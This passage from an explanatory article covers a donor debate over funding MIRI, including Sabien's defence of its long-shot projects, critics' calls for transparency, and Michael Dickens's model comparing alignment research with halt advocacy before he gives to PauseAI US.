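Sabien then said he personally thought the agent foundations team and the book had both been clear successes. He said that MIRI didn't usually divide a fixed budget among competing projects. It decided whether a project was worth doing and then looked for the money, sometimes from allies who would pay for that particular project. He also thought MIRI's projects succeeded about as often as its staff estimated they would.

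Sabien has a point about long shots, because their results are weak evidence about the people who choose them. Suppose each project at a well-run organisation has a 10% chance of success, and each project at a badly run one has a 2% chance. After ten projects, the well-run organisation still has a 35% chance of having no successes, and the badly run one 82%. A donor who initially thought an organisation was equally likely to be either kind, and then saw ten failures, should still think there is a 30% chance that it is well run.

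But if donors can't learn much from the results, they have more reason to ask how MIRI chooses its projects. Sabien's claim about MIRI's estimates would be a good answer if MIRI published the estimates it made at the start of each project, along with the outcomes. Without that record, donors have to take his word for it. MIRI could publish it and still pursue long shots, and it could leave out the details of dangerous research.

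MIRI had already met part of the request by publishing its 2026 budget. It also planned to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication and argument were working. But it is much easier to measure whether an article changes readers' minds than whether it makes an international agreement more likely.

Another critic on the forum thought MIRI needed more scrutiny than an ordinary charity because it wanted to influence national and international policy. The critic said even Yudkowsky accepted that his preferred policy might increase the risk of war. A badly designed policy could harm people who never chose to support it, which is a stronger reason for openness than the usual concern that failed research wastes donors' money. Sabien thought people had the burden of proof backwards, and that those building a powerful new technology should have to show it was a good idea.

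### A supporter who gave elsewhere

Michael Dickens, a donor who had surveyed AI policy work for Rethink Priorities, shared almost all of MIRI's views but not its certainty. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 50%. He didn't expect a worldwide halt, but he also didn't expect alignment research or milder regulation to prevent extinction. So he wanted to fund advocacy for a halt as the least bad plan, especially since such advocacy received much less money than technical research.

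Dickens had tried to quantify this a year earlier. He guessed that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that people would spend about $1 billion on it. A donation to alignment research could matter only by helping to bring total spending up to the amount needed, so it would have been almost useless if he had been sure of both figures. But he was very unsure of them, which left some chance that the two amounts were close. He estimated from his model that a donation to policy work was about three times as valuable as one to research.

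The model's result depended heavily on Dickens's guesses. With somewhat more pessimistic guesses, policy was more than 1,000 times as valuable as research. If he assumed that alignment researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help, research was more valuable. Dickens called his numbers made up and admitted that he had chosen policy before he built the model. The model is mainly useful for showing where donors disagree. Someone who thinks researchers will probably solve alignment in time has little reason to pay for MIRI's campaign, even if they share its fear of what would happen otherwise.

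Dickens thought the launch of MIRI's book had gone better than he would have predicted. He also preferred MIRI's policy research to any other group's, because MIRI started by asking which policies would prevent extinction, while most groups looked for something new to publish. He also counted it in MIRI's favour that it had been among his favourite organisations since 2015, which suggested to him that he would continue to like it.

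But he planned to give his $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns to members of Congress. He believed nobody else was running such campaigns on AI safety, and the group was small and had no support from grant-makers. With SFF's match, his $40,000 could have brought MIRI $80,000, which would cover less than four days of its planned 2026 budget.

Moskovitz's gift has strengthened the case for giving elsewhere, because a donor who wants a halt as much as MIRI does may now achieve more by supporting a poorer group campaigning for one. The main argument for continuing to give to MIRI is that Moskovitz may not repeat his gift, and MIRI would be safer with other supporters.
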